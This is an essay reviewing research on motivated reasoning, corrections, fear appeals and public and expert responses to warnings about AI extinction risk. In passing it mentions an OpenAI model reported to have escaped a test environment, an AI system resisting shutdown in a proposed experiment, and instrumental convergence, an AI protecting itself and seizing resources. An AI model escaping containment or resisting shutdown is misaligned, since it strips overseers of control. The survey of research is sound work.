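Overall, 59% of participants answered wrongly, which is worse than guessing. When the question was about skin cream, politics didn't affect people's accuracy, but numeracy affected it greatly, and 75% of people in the top tenth for numeracy were right. When it was about a gun ban, only 57% of the top tenth were right. Liberal Democrats did better when the table showed that the ban reduced crime, and conservative Republicans did better when it showed that the ban increased it.

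Being good with numbers seemed to make this worse. Using a statistical model, Kahan and colleagues estimated that people whose side the correct answer favoured were more likely to read the table correctly than people on the other side. The gap was 25 percentage points among those who had answered three numeracy questions correctly and 45 points among those who had answered seven correctly.

Kahan and colleagues call this motivated numeracy. On their account, everyone starts with a quick look at the table and stops there if they like what they see. Otherwise they look for a mistake, which only people who are good with numbers can find. If they are right, better teaching of mathematics or science would do little to settle political disputes about facts. That is a bold conclusion to draw from a 20-point difference (45 versus 25) with a margin of error of plus or minus 16 points.

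Prior belief offers another explanation. Just as a householder would check the meter after getting an electricity bill ten times the usual amount, a person who sincerely thinks gun bans reduce crime has good reason to look twice at a table that seems to show the opposite. In an unexpected finding that supports this explanation, participants were about 26 points more likely to be right when the correct answer was that crime rose under the ban, whatever their politics. Kahan and colleagues suggest that many people across the political spectrum expected the ban to fail. If so, loyalty to one party cannot explain that expectation, because supporters of both parties shared it.

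### Repeating the experiment

Other researchers soon had trouble reproducing the result. Kahan's research group, the Cultural Cognition Project (2017), published a guest post that questioned whether one early failed replication had been a fair test. The original researchers also argued that small samples of easily recruited volunteers could miss the effect.

Later teams used larger samples. In *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021), Persson and colleagues tested about 3,000 people. They again found that people tended to read the table in line with their politics, but found no good evidence that this tendency grew with numeracy in the way the theory predicts.

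Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) ran the strongest test so far, reported in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*. They used the original four figures with 2,355 people from a panel built to represent the American population. One of the original researchers had confirmed beforehand that the panel was representative enough to meet the earlier criticism. Each participant saw a table about gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxation. People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the correct answer suited their politics. Those who were better with numbers read it correctly more often, and their advantage was the same whether or not the answer suited their politics.

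On gun control alone, the pattern leaned the other way. The less numerate half were 19 percentage points more likely to be right when the answer suited them, compared with 2 points for the more numerate half. This difference may be due to chance.

Stagnaro and colleagues also checked whether prior belief explained the political bias. People were about 6 points more likely to be right when the answer matched what they already believed about the policy. Controlling for this reduced the effect of politics only from 9.3 points to 8.1. So a motive beyond prior belief seems to contribute to the bias, unless the researchers measured prior belief too roughly to remove all its influence.

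Yu and Opfer (2024), in *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*, sorted their 1,000 participants in two ways. More numerate people were not more biased when sorted by political identity, but they were, as in the original study, when sorted by their earlier opinions about whether gun control reduces crime. Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2019), in *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning*, gave 746 people in Western Europe an immigration version of the task. They reproduced the basic bias but, like Stagnaro's team, found no sign that it was greater among more numerate people.

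The bias also shrinks when the figures are easier to read. In *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases*, Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge from a table whether allowing Muslim prayer rooms in German towns increased support for Islamic extremism. People's first answers leaned towards their ideology. The researchers then showed them the same table again, with either instructions for doing the calculation or the percentages added. The instructions reduced the bias only slightly, but the percentages reduced it substantially. Seeing the table twice cannot fully explain the improvement, because the people who got only the instructions also saw it twice. Yu and Opfer likewise found that drawing the figures as shaded lines made people 75% more accurate, whether or not the answer suited their politics.

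Much of the misreading therefore seems to happen because people fall back on their opinions when a problem is hard and they have no incentive to get it right. Campaigners should find this easier to deal with than if the most able people were using their skill to avoid the truth.

### Whether evidence backfires

In 2005 and 2006, Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler ran five experiments with undergraduates at a Catholic university in the American Midwest. The students read invented news articles in which a politician made a doubtful claim, and some articles included a correction. In two of the experiments, the correction strengthened the false belief among students already inclined to hold it. For example, conservatives who read a correction saying that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction became more likely to believe that it had them.

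Journalists often reported this backfire effect as proof that facts don't change minds. Nyhan, one of its two discoverers, rejects that reading in *Why “backfire effects” do not explain the durability of political misperceptions* (2021). He points out that the effect did not appear in the other three experiments, and that later research suggests it is "extremely rare in practice".

Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter did much of that later research. The journalism organisation Poynter (2016) reported their early results from giving 8,100 people corrections on 36 issues. Only the correction about Iraqi weapons backfired, and a more simply worded version of it did not. Writing for the Social Science Research Council, they explained that they had chosen contentious subjects, including climate change and crime, to make backfiring as likely as possible. They also ran telephone surveys to reach older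 and more conservative people. In total, they tested 52 issues on more than 10,100 people and concluded that no correction reliably backfired.

A factual correction is a fairly mild challenge, and people might resist harder when the evidence counts against a policy they care about, as Taber and Lodge's students seemed to. Guess and Coppock tested this in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (2018), with three experiments on gun control, the minimum wage and the death penalty. One used a nationally representative sample, and the other two recruited people on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks.

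Guess and Coppock's design had the comparison group that Taber and Lodge's lacked. Evidence for gun control backfires if opponents who read it end up more opposed than similar opponents who didn't. Guess and Coppock found no sign of this, even in conditions where theory suggested it was most likely. Average opinion moved in the direction of the evidence in all three experiments. *Errata On Guess and Coppock (2020)* later corrected some participant counts and a misprinted table without changing that conclusion.

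Coppock (2022), in *Persuasion in Parallel*, argues from a series of such experiments that people on opposite sides of politics change their minds in the same direction and by roughly the same amount. Suppose 80% of one party and 20% of the other support a gun law, and a good argument raises support by three percentage points in each. The parties are still 60 points apart, so someone who looked only at the gap would miss the change.

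The changes are small, but Coppock (2016) ran 20 survey experiments and found that most of the effects lasted at least ten days. This is some reason to think the effect of Hoes and Gilardi's extinction headlines could also outlast the survey, but ten days is too short to show what would remain after a year.

Even if corrections work, many false beliefs survive them. Nyhan's explanation is that the effects of corrections fade and that corrections often reach the wrong people, while politicians go on repeating the false claim. The share of Americans who believed Barack Obama was born in the United States rose after he released his full birth certificate in April 2011, but by 2012 it had fallen back to its earlier level. In the weeks before the 2016 election, only 3% of people who read a false article on an untrustworthy website also read the fact-check of it.

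People can also accept a fact without changing their opinion of a policy. In some studies, they believed a correction but interpreted it to suit their side, for instance by blaming someone else.

### Climate change and trust in sources

Experiments on climate change give similar results. Nyhan cites research in which people became more likely to say that humans are changing the climate after they were told about the scientific consensus. But surveys also show that the Americans who understand science best are the most divided by party on the subject. Kahan and colleagues took this as further evidence that skilled reasoners use their skill to defend their side.

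In a 2022 national study in the United States, Fischer, Huff and Said tested whether science literacy drives motivated reasoning about climate change and found no evidence that it does. A simpler explanation for the survey results is that people who follow science closely may also follow politics closely, and so know better what the politicians and commentators they trust think about climate change.

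The political scientists James Druckman and Mary McGrath argued more broadly in *Nature Climate Change* in 2019 that much of what looks like motivated reasoning about climate could come from people who want the right answer but disagree about whom to believe. Someone who thinks academics say whatever wins them grants, and who trusts a local weather forecaster who doubts climate change, may learn nothing from a report by a national academy of sciences.

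Their argument does not prove that people who doubt climate change are unbiased, because doubters may distrust academics for what academics say about the climate. If so, doubters may also stop trusting the forecaster once the forecaster agrees with the academics, and a campaigner might do better to offer a climate policy that doubters could accept.

Climate experiments also show how easily a researcher could mistake a general expectation for political bias. In both studies in *Motivated reasoning about climate change*, participants read tables from invented research on climate regulation. More of them read the table correctly when it counted against regulation than when it supported regulation. The researchers could measure this difference only because they used both versions of the table.

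### Technologies without settled opinions

Most participants in the studies on guns and climate already knew which side they were on. To see how people respond before they have taken sides, Kahan and four colleagues published an experiment in 2009 on nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms and molecules. In polls, the few Americans who knew much about nanotechnology tended to like it more than others did, so some researchers expected support to grow as people became familiar with it.

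Kahan's team gave all participants a bare description of nanotechnology and gave some of them balanced information about its possible benefits and risks. Individualists mostly saw benefits and egalitarians mostly saw risks, but this split appeared mainly among those who read the extra information. The information did not make people more favourable overall. The team suggested that the polls had reflected the fact that people who choose to read about new technology mostly like it already.

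This seems to conflict with Taber and Lodge's finding that people with weak opinions show little bias. Both could be true if the participants applied strong beliefs about industry in general to a case they hadn't considered before. Someone who remembers asbestos has reason to give the paragraph on risks more weight than someone who thinks earlier scares were overblown. The usual explanation from cultural cognition, that people protect their standing with friends and family, fits less well here because hardly anyone's friends or family had a position on nanotechnology.

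A division in one experiment also does not mean a national dispute will follow. Nanotechnology never became a partisan issue like guns or climate. Kahan and colleagues write that very few facts ever become symbols of group identity, and that the health risk of mobile phones, for example, has not, at least in the United States.

The parties did take sides on a more recent subject, Covid-19. *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* tested 1,114 people on the same kind of table, with figures about masks, lockdowns, vaccines and hydroxychloroquine, a drug that some politicians had promoted as a treatment. Democrats and Republicans read the tables equally well, whichever result the tables showed. Public argument between the parties was apparently not enough to distort how their supporters read the figures, or had not yet gone on long enough.

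### How far AI resembles these debates

Americans' opinions on AI in late 2026 are firmer than their opinions on nanotechnology were in 2009, but weaker than those on gun control. Most Americans have used AI or read about it, and many have an opinion on whether it is dangerous. But few have defended that opinion for years, and people tend to rank AI below other problems. If they respond like the participants with weaker opinions in Taber and Lodge's experiments, most people who hear a warning will not search it hard for flaws. They may be just as open to the next article they read, even if it argues that the danger is exaggerated.

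The largest difference between AI risk and guns or climate is party identity. Taber and Lodge's students could tell from the label "NRA" which side an argument would take. If an experimenter built the same board for AI, with labels such as "OpenAI", "Republican Party" and "professor of computer science", few people could predict from the labels which arguments would say that AI might cause extinction. Neither main American party has made belief in that danger a test of loyalty. A voter can therefore change their mind about it without upsetting their friends, which on Kahan's theory should make the evidence easier to accept. Voters could lose that freedom quickly if the parties took opposite sides.

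Like gun and climate regulation, restrictions on AI face organised opposition from companies, some of them very rich, that would lose a lot of money. Unusually, though, the heads of several leading AI companies signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk. Listeners who distrust industry may take such a warning as advertising, so critics can accuse it of alarmism whether their audience likes or dislikes technology companies.

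The evidence is also different. Crime figures and temperature records describe things that have already happened, and a careful reader can check what they show. Some claims about AI can be checked too, such as the claim that a system broke out of a test environment or that a certain share of researchers expect a catastrophe. The experiments with tables and corrections suggest that people of any politics will mostly accept such claims if someone presents them clearly. They are much weaker evidence of how people will treat a forecast of human extinction, which nobody can check in that way.

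## Studies of who changes their mind about AI

Voting habits predict who will accept a new claim about AI less well than they predict who will accept one about guns, so researchers have also grouped people by how much they like AI, how they expect it to affect jobs, and how much they have already heard about its dangers. The studies tested claims ranging from how well a computer issues parking permits to whether AI will wipe out humanity, and findings about parking permits may not apply to claims about extinction.

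### Liking AI and misreading a table

In *Motivated reasoning about artificial intelligence in public policy*, Hemesath and Tepe (2025) gave Germans the kind of table that Kahan's team had used for skin cream and gun bans. They ran two preregistered experiments on members of an online panel. The first, with 1,692 people, compared council clerks with an AI system that issued parking permits. The second, with 2,464 people, compared ordinary cars with self-driving ones, and psychiatrists with a program that predicted whether prisoners would commit another serious crime after early release.

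Some participants saw these figures for parking permits:

| | Satisfied applicants | Dissatisfied applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Clerks handled the application | 348 | 98 |
| AI handled the application | 202 | 41 |

As with the skin cream, participants had to compare rates. The clerks satisfied 348 of 446 people (78%) and the AI system 202 of 243 (83%), so the AI system did better. Other participants saw the two rows of figures swapped, so for them the correct answer was the clerks.

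People can misread such a table just because they are bad at arithmetic. To separate that from bias, Hemesath and Tepe gave about half the participants the same figures with neutral labels, such as "Municipality A" and "Municipality B". These participants could not tell which answer favoured AI, so their opinion of it should have made no difference. Everyone had already filled in a standard questionnaire about how useful, exciting, sinister or error-prone they found AI. The researchers used those answers to score, from 0 to 1, how well the correct reading of the table suited each person's view of AI. An enthusiast would usually score high if the AI system did better and low if the clerks did. If this score predicted correct answers only when the labels mentioned AI, then people's attitudes had affected their reading.

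This happened in the experiment on parking permits. People whose attitudes best matched the correct answer were about 20 percentage points more likely to get it right than people who saw neutral labels. Those whose attitudes conflicted with it most were more than 20 points less likely to do so. The experiment on cars gave a similar result. In the experiment on prisoners, an unwelcome answer made people worse at reading the table, but a welcome one made them no better.

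The German spread of 40 points compares opposite ends of a scale, while the 9-point political bias that Stagnaro's team found in the United States is an average over everyone, so the two figures measure different things. The German participants also found the task hard. Only 52% of those in the parking experiment answered correctly, barely above the 50% expected from guessing, compared with 66% for cars and 61% for prisoners.

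Hemesath and Tepe expected people's views on regulation to bias them too, since someone who wants the government to restrain AI might not want to hear that AI works well. These views made no significant difference when the topic was parking permits. They seemed to matter slightly for cars, but the same was true in the group with neutral labels, where they could not have mattered, so the researchers advise caution. The effect was clear only when the topic was prisoners, where people whose views on regulation clashed with the correct answer were up to 15 points less likely to find it.

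One explanation Hemesath and Tepe offer is that German parties had not argued much about AI, so few people felt strongly about regulating it, whereas liking or fearing AI is more emotional and related to personality. Using AI to forecast crime may be an exception because it touches on public safety, justice and trust in the state, which people already argued about. This is a guess, since the researchers did not ask about crime or trust in government.

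A simpler possibility is that wanting regulation is a poor guide to what someone hopes the table will show. A person may want strict rules for AI because it works well and will soon be everywhere. In the German data, wanting stricter regulation was only weakly related to disliking AI, with a correlation of 0.31, where 1 is a perfect match. Answers to the regulation questions were also so weakly related to each other that the researchers kept only one question for the main analysis. When they tried another, about whether people should judge AI's benefits and drawbacks for themselves, the effects were in the same direction and stronger. Better questions might therefore have revealed more bias from views on regulation.

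Hemesath and Tepe call their result motivated reasoning, but prior belief could also produce it, as with the gun-ban tables. The neutral labels rule out poor arithmetic as the explanation, but they remove both people's expectations and their wishes, so they cannot show which mattered. Hemesath and Tepe suggest attributing the figures to different sources, such as an independent scientific body or a partisan think tank, to see how much weight people give to evidence they dislike.

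The result suggests that people who find AI sinister may misread figures showing that self-driving cars are safe, just as enthusiasts may misread figures showing that the cars are dangerous. Part of the audience for a warning about AI is therefore likely to accept it too easily.

### What a politician's speech can change

People who have trouble interpreting an unwelcome table may still take in unwelcome messages. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. The researchers first tested what participants knew, paying a small bonus for correct answers. Asked for the number of industrial robots per 1,000 workers in their country, only about 12% came within five of the correct figure, and most guessed too high. Asked how chatbots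 such as ChatGPT work, 24% chose the correct answer, that they predict patterns, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing among the three options.

Even so, 66% of respondents expected AI to reduce the number of jobs within five years, and 64% wanted politicians to intervene on AI and automation.

Battiston and colleagues then had most participants read a short speech by an invented politician. In the optimistic speech, the politician promised new jobs and policies to promote AI. In the pessimistic one, the politician predicted profits for "tech tycoons" but fewer jobs and lower wages, and promised to protect workers. A balanced speech combined the two. A comparison group of 3,304 people read no speech. The table shows how much each speech changed people's answers relative to that group, in percentage points.

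| Speech | Want politicians to intervene | Mention job losses when giving reasons | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | No clear effect |

The petitions were real, hosted on Change.org, and participants could choose an optimistic, a balanced or a pessimistic one. Almost 43% said they would sign, but only about 3% did. Some of that drop may be because the survey company allowed the link to the website only at the very end. Of those who signed, 52% chose the balanced petition, 36% the pessimistic one and 12% the optimistic one. The researchers could not match these signatures to the speeches, so the last column of the table measures only what people said they would do.

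Participants wrote down what they thought AI was doing to jobs, then read a speech. The speeches mostly influenced people who had disagreed with them. The optimistic speech reduced demand for intervention only among pessimists, and the pessimistic speech increased talk of job losses mostly among optimists. There was no sign of a backfire effect. But the difference between the groups partly reflects how the researchers asked the questions. A pessimist who already wanted politicians to intervene, and already gave job losses as the reason, could not say yes any more firmly after a pessimistic speech. So the experiment shows that people did not reject an unwelcome speech, but it doesn't show that the speeches were more convincing to people who disagreed with them than to people who already agreed.

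This fits with the German results better than it may seem, because the studies asked different questions. Hemesath and Tepe asked people what a table showed, while Battiston's team asked what they wanted politicians to do. A person can read a table carelessly because it contradicts their opinion and still move a little towards the view argued in an opposing speech.

People with no clear opinion beforehand accounted for most of the fall in willingness to sign. Battiston and colleagues conclude that raising the subject of AI tends to demobilise voters, which may be why politicians avoid it. Their evidence comes from the optimistic and balanced speeches. The pessimistic speech, the closest to a warning, did not put people off signing. It raised willingness by about 7 points among people over 65, but the researchers looked at many subgroups, so this result could be due to chance.

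When the researchers questioned 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, those who had read different speeches no longer differed in the policies they wanted. By then, Donald Trump had won the American election and the German government had collapsed. The speeches also contained no new facts to remember, only claims and promises. Battiston's team cites earlier research in which the effects of such messages faded sooner than those of information.

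Good news about AI can also change opinions. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) told some of their 2,142 American participants about ways AI could help the environment. These participants became more optimistic about AI's environmental effects and less supportive of regulation. People persuaded by a warning about AI may return to their earlier views when a company advertises its benefits.

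### Whether politics predicts the response

Battiston and colleagues found no significant difference in how people on the left and right responded to the speeches. They also describe the results as similar across countries, although the pessimistic speech raised demand for intervention by about 11 points in Italy, 6 in the United States and less than 3 in Germany. Because the invented politician had no party, the experiment cannot show what would happen if one party's leader took up the message.

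In a survey of seven countries, *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also found that left-right ideology made no significant difference to support for regulating AI. People who knew more about AI, or thought it riskier, were more in favour of regulation. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women that the consultancy Engagious held in the United States in July and August. Participants turned a dial to show how they felt as they listened to messages about AI. One argument worked with all four groups. It began with present problems such as lost jobs and harm to children, went on to an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment, and only then raised the prospect of catastrophe. Focus groups are small, and these had no comparison group, so they are weak evidence that anyone changed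 their mind.

Other research suggests that party has already begun to matter. PsyPost's *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* describes a study in which people's party tended to predict their position on regulating technology. The researchers expected AI to become part of existing disputes over companies, unions and markets, and thought politicians could easily exploit the divisions. This is compatible with Battiston's result, because Democrats and Republicans can start from different positions and still move equally far when they hear the same speech.

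Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, surveyed 129 offices of state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022 and examined how Idaho, Colorado and Illinois passed laws on AI. At first, members of both parties often supported the same measures. Neither party had a settled position, and legislators listened to academics whom both sides trusted. Agreement became harder as AI became tied to issues the parties already fought over, lobbyists became better organised, and mild proposals gave way to stricter ones. Even then, party did not always predict views on AI. Jacobson and colleagues cite a study in which Democrats were more willing than Republicans to let the police use AI for controversial purposes such as predicting crime, even though Democrats trust the police less.

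### Experts who read one article

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) tested whether AI specialists, who can follow the technical details, are easy to persuade with a good argument. He emailed 1,090 people with graduate training, publications or work experience in machine learning, and 111 took part. Two-thirds of the participants were academics, and about 9% worked on AI safety.

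Field randomly assigned each participant one of four readings. In the first, Stuart Russell, the author of a leading AI textbook, explains why advanced systems might pursue the wrong goals. The second was Bill Joy's well-known warning about dangerous technologies, which is mostly about technologies other than AI. The third, by Leopold Aschenbrenner, vividly describes very rapid AI progress in the near future. The fourth was a neutral *WIRED* article about a way to stop people misusing AI, which does not mention human extinction. Before and after reading, participants rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated".

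None of the readings changed participants' answers by more than chance could explain, though the answers shifted slightly towards more concern. Participants found Russell's article the most plausible. The written comments show that some thought the authors were exaggerating. One complained of "the usual dramatic narrativization of events", and two objected that the author had simply extended a trend line into the future.

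The result does not show that experts cannot be persuaded. Only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 for each article, so the experiment could have detected only a large change. A short extract may also be too little to shift an opinion formed over years of work.

Field thinks that many doubters don't know the arguments. Of the participants, 63% had either never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. It is the idea that an AI with almost any goal would have reason to protect itself and gain resources, because both would help it reach that goal. Participants who were less familiar with such ideas tended to be less worried. Of those who knew about "scalable oversight", which means methods of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that we can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest.

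Worry could also lead to familiarity, because people who find the danger convincing have a reason to study it, and some make it their job. The safety researchers in the sample naturally knew the vocabulary. The link is also fairly weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence accounts for only about 5% of the variation in whether people thought the risks overstated. If ignorance were the main reason for doubt, Russell's explanation might have shifted people's views more than it did, although the groups were so small that this is only weak evidence.

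### Newcomers and experts at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard University. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised objections he had collected from colleagues, and the audience asked questions for another 13. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports two surveys of the audience, one before the event and one after. In each, people estimated how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, assuming that companies went ahead largely unimpeded. They chose one of seven ranges, such as 40–60%. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys.

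The average answer rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people chose the same range both times. Kestin and Soares report a rise in the median from 50% to 70%, because the median answer moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. This overstates the change, since a few people crossing 60% were enough to move the median by a whole range.

Those who moved were mostly people who had heard little about the subject before:

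| Familiarity before the event | People | Moved up | Did not move | Moved down | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |

These percentages come from small groups. Nine of the 15 newcomers (60%) moved up, and two of the ten experts (20%) moved down. None of the experts moved up, but there would be about an 8% chance of that even if experts were as likely to move up as people who had heard "a great deal". The experts may therefore be no different from other well-informed attendees.

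The audience had also chosen to attend an evening talk about a book with an alarming title. Before the talk, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll. The average attendee already put the risk at about 50%, whereas the median AI researcher said 5% in a 2023 survey with a similar question. People who think the idea is absurd probably stayed at home, so the event offers little evidence about how to persuade them.

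The study had no comparison group that answered both surveys without hearing the talk. People who have just listened to a speaker for an hour may also feel they ought to agree with him, even in an anonymous survey. Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If people who were unmoved by the talk were more likely to skip the second, the results exaggerate its effect. Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the talk. Attendees who found it eye-opening might then decide that they had known very little before, and this alone could make newcomers look easier to persuade.

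An informal poll suggests how much people's answers change for no good reason. In *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, Nathan Young and a colleague asked Americans how likely very advanced AI was to cause human extinction or something close to it, showed them one short argument and asked again. In the main round, with 500 people, 20% gave a higher figure, 15% a lower one, and 65% the same one. One "argument" said only that AI might contribute a lot to making music. People rated it more compelling than most of the real arguments, though it was among the worst at raising their estimates. The Harvard result was much more lopsided, with 33% moving up and 7% moving down. Random changes of mind probably don't explain that difference, but a wish to agree with the speaker might.

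The poll also produced an example of how prior belief matters. The argument from expert opinion lowered people's estimates most, probably because it gave the experts' figure as around 5%. Anyone who had started at the median answer, 11%, would have learned that experts were less worried than they were. In a small earlier round, the researchers printed counterarguments below each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimates while seven raised them. People at Harvard also heard counterarguments, but Soares was there to answer them.

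### Why an expert might not move

Experts had probably already heard most of what Soares said, so they would learn little from hearing it again. If newcomers raised their estimates and experts didn't, that wouldn't necessarily mean the experts were stubborn.

Even a new argument should move an expert less, because the expert already knows many others. As a rough illustration, suppose people estimate a risk by averaging the considerations they know. A newcomer knows two, which average 50%, and then hears a third that suggests 90%. The newcomer's estimate rises to 63%, which falls in a higher range on the survey. An expert who knows 20 considerations, also averaging 50%, hears the same argument, and the expert's estimate rises to 52%, which is still in the 40–60% range. The survey records a change only for the newcomer, although both people gave the new argument the same weight as each of their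 other considerations.

Two details in the Harvard data fit this account. Familiarity was not significantly related to people's estimates before the event, so starting at the top of the scale does not explain why the experts' estimates stayed put. People's first estimates also did not significantly predict who would move. Kestin and Soares could have missed a weak relationship with 89 people, but what people had already heard seems to have mattered more than their initial estimate of the risk.

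In Battiston's experiment, by contrast, people who knew little about AI did not respond to the speeches significantly differently from the rest. The two studies measured different kinds of knowledge. Someone who had read about existential risk would find Soares's talk very familiar, but knowing how a chatbot works would not make a politician's speech about jobs any more familiar.

Kestin and Soares suggest that the two experts who lowered their estimates may have been better able to judge the objections. Kestin had asked, for example, whether systems trained on human writing might understand human goals better than earlier kinds of AI. Or the experts may simply have wavered between neighbouring ranges.

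None of this shows that experts are free of bias, and those who have publicly argued for one side may be more prone to it, as Little and Nunnari's participants were. Researchers could test this by showing some experts unpublished results in which a new AI system resists being shut down, and showing others results in which it doesn't. If both groups readily changed their estimates, stubbornness would be a poor explanation for the experts who gave the same answer after an hour with Soares as they had before.

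## Experiments on dire warnings about climate and other dangers

Soares's warning raised the average estimate at Harvard, but his audience had chosen to come. Since the 1950s, psychologists have tested frightening messages, called fear appeals, on less willing audiences, mostly to get people to look after their health. On average fear appeals work, although they change what people say more reliably than what they do. The best-known evidence that dire warnings about climate change backfire comes from two experiments with a total of 142 participants.

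### Teeth, tetanus and what to do about them

In 1953, Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach published an experiment in which American high-school students heard one of three talks about dental hygiene. The most frightening talk included pictures of diseased gums and warned that neglect could lead to cancer or blindness. The mildest mostly avoided such pictures and warnings. Students who heard the frightening talk were the most worried afterwards but changed their habits least. A week later, a net 8% of them had moved towards the recommended way of brushing, compared with 36% of those who heard the mild talk. Janis and Feshbach suggested that people who are frightened but not reassured protect themselves by ignoring the danger.

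In 1965, Howard Leventhal and his colleagues gave Yale students one of two booklets about tetanus, one more frightening than the other. The more frightening booklet made students more worried and keener to be vaccinated, but no more likely to get the injection. Some students also received a map showing the campus health centre and had to work out when they could stop there. About 28% of this group got the injection, compared with 3% of those who received only the recommendation.

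In the 1990s, the communication researcher Kim Witte built on that difference. Witte proposed that people who hear a warning first judge how serious the danger is and whether it could affect them. If they feel threatened, they then consider whether they can do anything that would work. People who believe they can, a belief psychologists call efficacy, try to reduce the danger, while the rest try to reduce their fear by denying the danger or avoiding the subject. If Witte is right, an extinction warning that offers people nothing to do should be among the least effective messages.

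The largest review of the evidence supports only part of this. In 2015, Melanie Tannenbaum, Dolores Albarracín and their colleagues combined the results of 127 articles published between 1962 and 2014, covering 248 separate samples and more than 27,000 people. Fear appeals shifted attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction by an average of 0.29 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the comparison group to about the 61st percentile. The effect was roughly twice as large when the message also told people how to avoid the danger, but messages without such advice still worked. In *There is something to fear* (University of Illinois, 2015), Albarracín says of fear appeals that there are "no identifiable circumstances under which they backfire".

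Journals prefer studies that find an effect, so studies in which fear appeals failed may not have been published. Palosaari, Herne and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of fear on donations to climate change mitigation*, say this publication bias partly explains why, after 70 years of research, there is still disagreement about how threats affect behaviour. The bias could easily have inflated the average of 0.29. It is less likely to have hidden many cases in which a warning made people do the opposite, because journals also favour surprising results.

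There is also much less evidence about how fear appeals affect what people do than about how they affect attitudes. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviews 54 articles, 42 of them from 2020 or later. Fear appeals generally improved attitudes to vaccines and intentions to get vaccinated. Only one of the studies measured whether people got vaccinated. In that study, Sato and Takasaki showed people a flipchart about tetanus with or without frightening material, and the vaccination rate was the same either way.

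Most of these messages concerned dangers that a person can largely avoid alone. Someone who fears tetanus can get vaccinated. The bus driver in Ohio can't protect herself from a superintelligence, and steps such as writing to her senator would help only if many other people took them too. For this reason, climate change is a closer comparison.

### Belief in a just world

In 2011, Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer, then at the University of California, Berkeley, published the study that people cite most often against dire climate messages. It tested whether such messages put off people who believe strongly in a just world.

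The Association for Psychological Science's *Dire Messages About Global Warming Can Backfire, Study Shows* describes a first experiment with 97 Berkeley undergraduates. The students rated their agreement with statements expressing belief in a just world, such as "I am confident that justice always prevails over injustice", then read a news article that opened with findings from the UN's climate panel. Half read a version that ended with the apocalyptic consequences of warming, and the rest read one that ended with possible solutions, such as technology to cut emissions. Students who read the dire ending became more sceptical about global warming, especially if they believed strongly in a just world. Strong believers in a just world who read the hopeful ending became less sceptical.

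In the second experiment, Feinberg and Willer tried to change the belief itself. Half of the 45 volunteers unscrambled sentences with the message that justice will prevail, and the rest unscrambled sentences with the message that it often won't. Everyone then watched two campaign videos, one of a train speeding towards a small girl and the other of anxious children imitating a ticking clock while describing the devastation to come. Kaplan, in *Why dire climate warnings boost skepticism*, reports that the volunteers who had unscrambled the optimistic sentences scored 29% higher on scepticism afterwards than the others, and 21% lower on willingness to reduce their carbon footprint. These percentages compare average scores. On the six-point scepticism scale, for example, averages of 2.0 and 2.6 would differ by about 29%.

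Neither experiment compared a severe warning with a moderate one. In the first, the endings differed in how much hope they offered as well as in how frightening they were. The result could mean that people reject a terrible forecast, or that they accept one more easily when it comes with a way out. In the second, everybody saw the same frightening videos, and only the sentences differed. No group had neutral sentences, so thoughts of justice may have made people more sceptical, or thoughts of injustice may have made them less so.

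Willer and Feinberg later described both messages in their 2011 study as dire, and said that only one presented the problem as solvable (Willer, Abeles and colleagues, 2021, *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change*). They also wrote that the original experiments were too small and that public opinion on climate had changed since. They proposed several replications with 6,860 participants in total, about 48 times as many as in 2011.

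The criticism of the sample size is serious. A study with 22 or 23 people in each group would detect an effect as large as the average fear appeal's only about 15% of the time. Clear results from studies that small are often exaggerated or flukes. The 2021 paper is a plan for the larger test and contains no results from it.

Other researchers have since varied the endings of climate appeals and found the opposite. In two American experiments, with 200 and 449 people, those who read or watched an appeal with a pessimistic ending rated the risk from global warming about 0.4 points higher, on a scale from 0 to 7, than those given an optimistic one. In a third experiment, with 1,115 people, those who read an ending that said it was too late to turn things around were just as likely as the others to believe that their own actions influence climate change. Witte's theory and common sense would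 both suggest that they would be less likely to believe this. These experiments did not measure belief in a just world, so we cannot tell whether a minority of strong believers responded differently.

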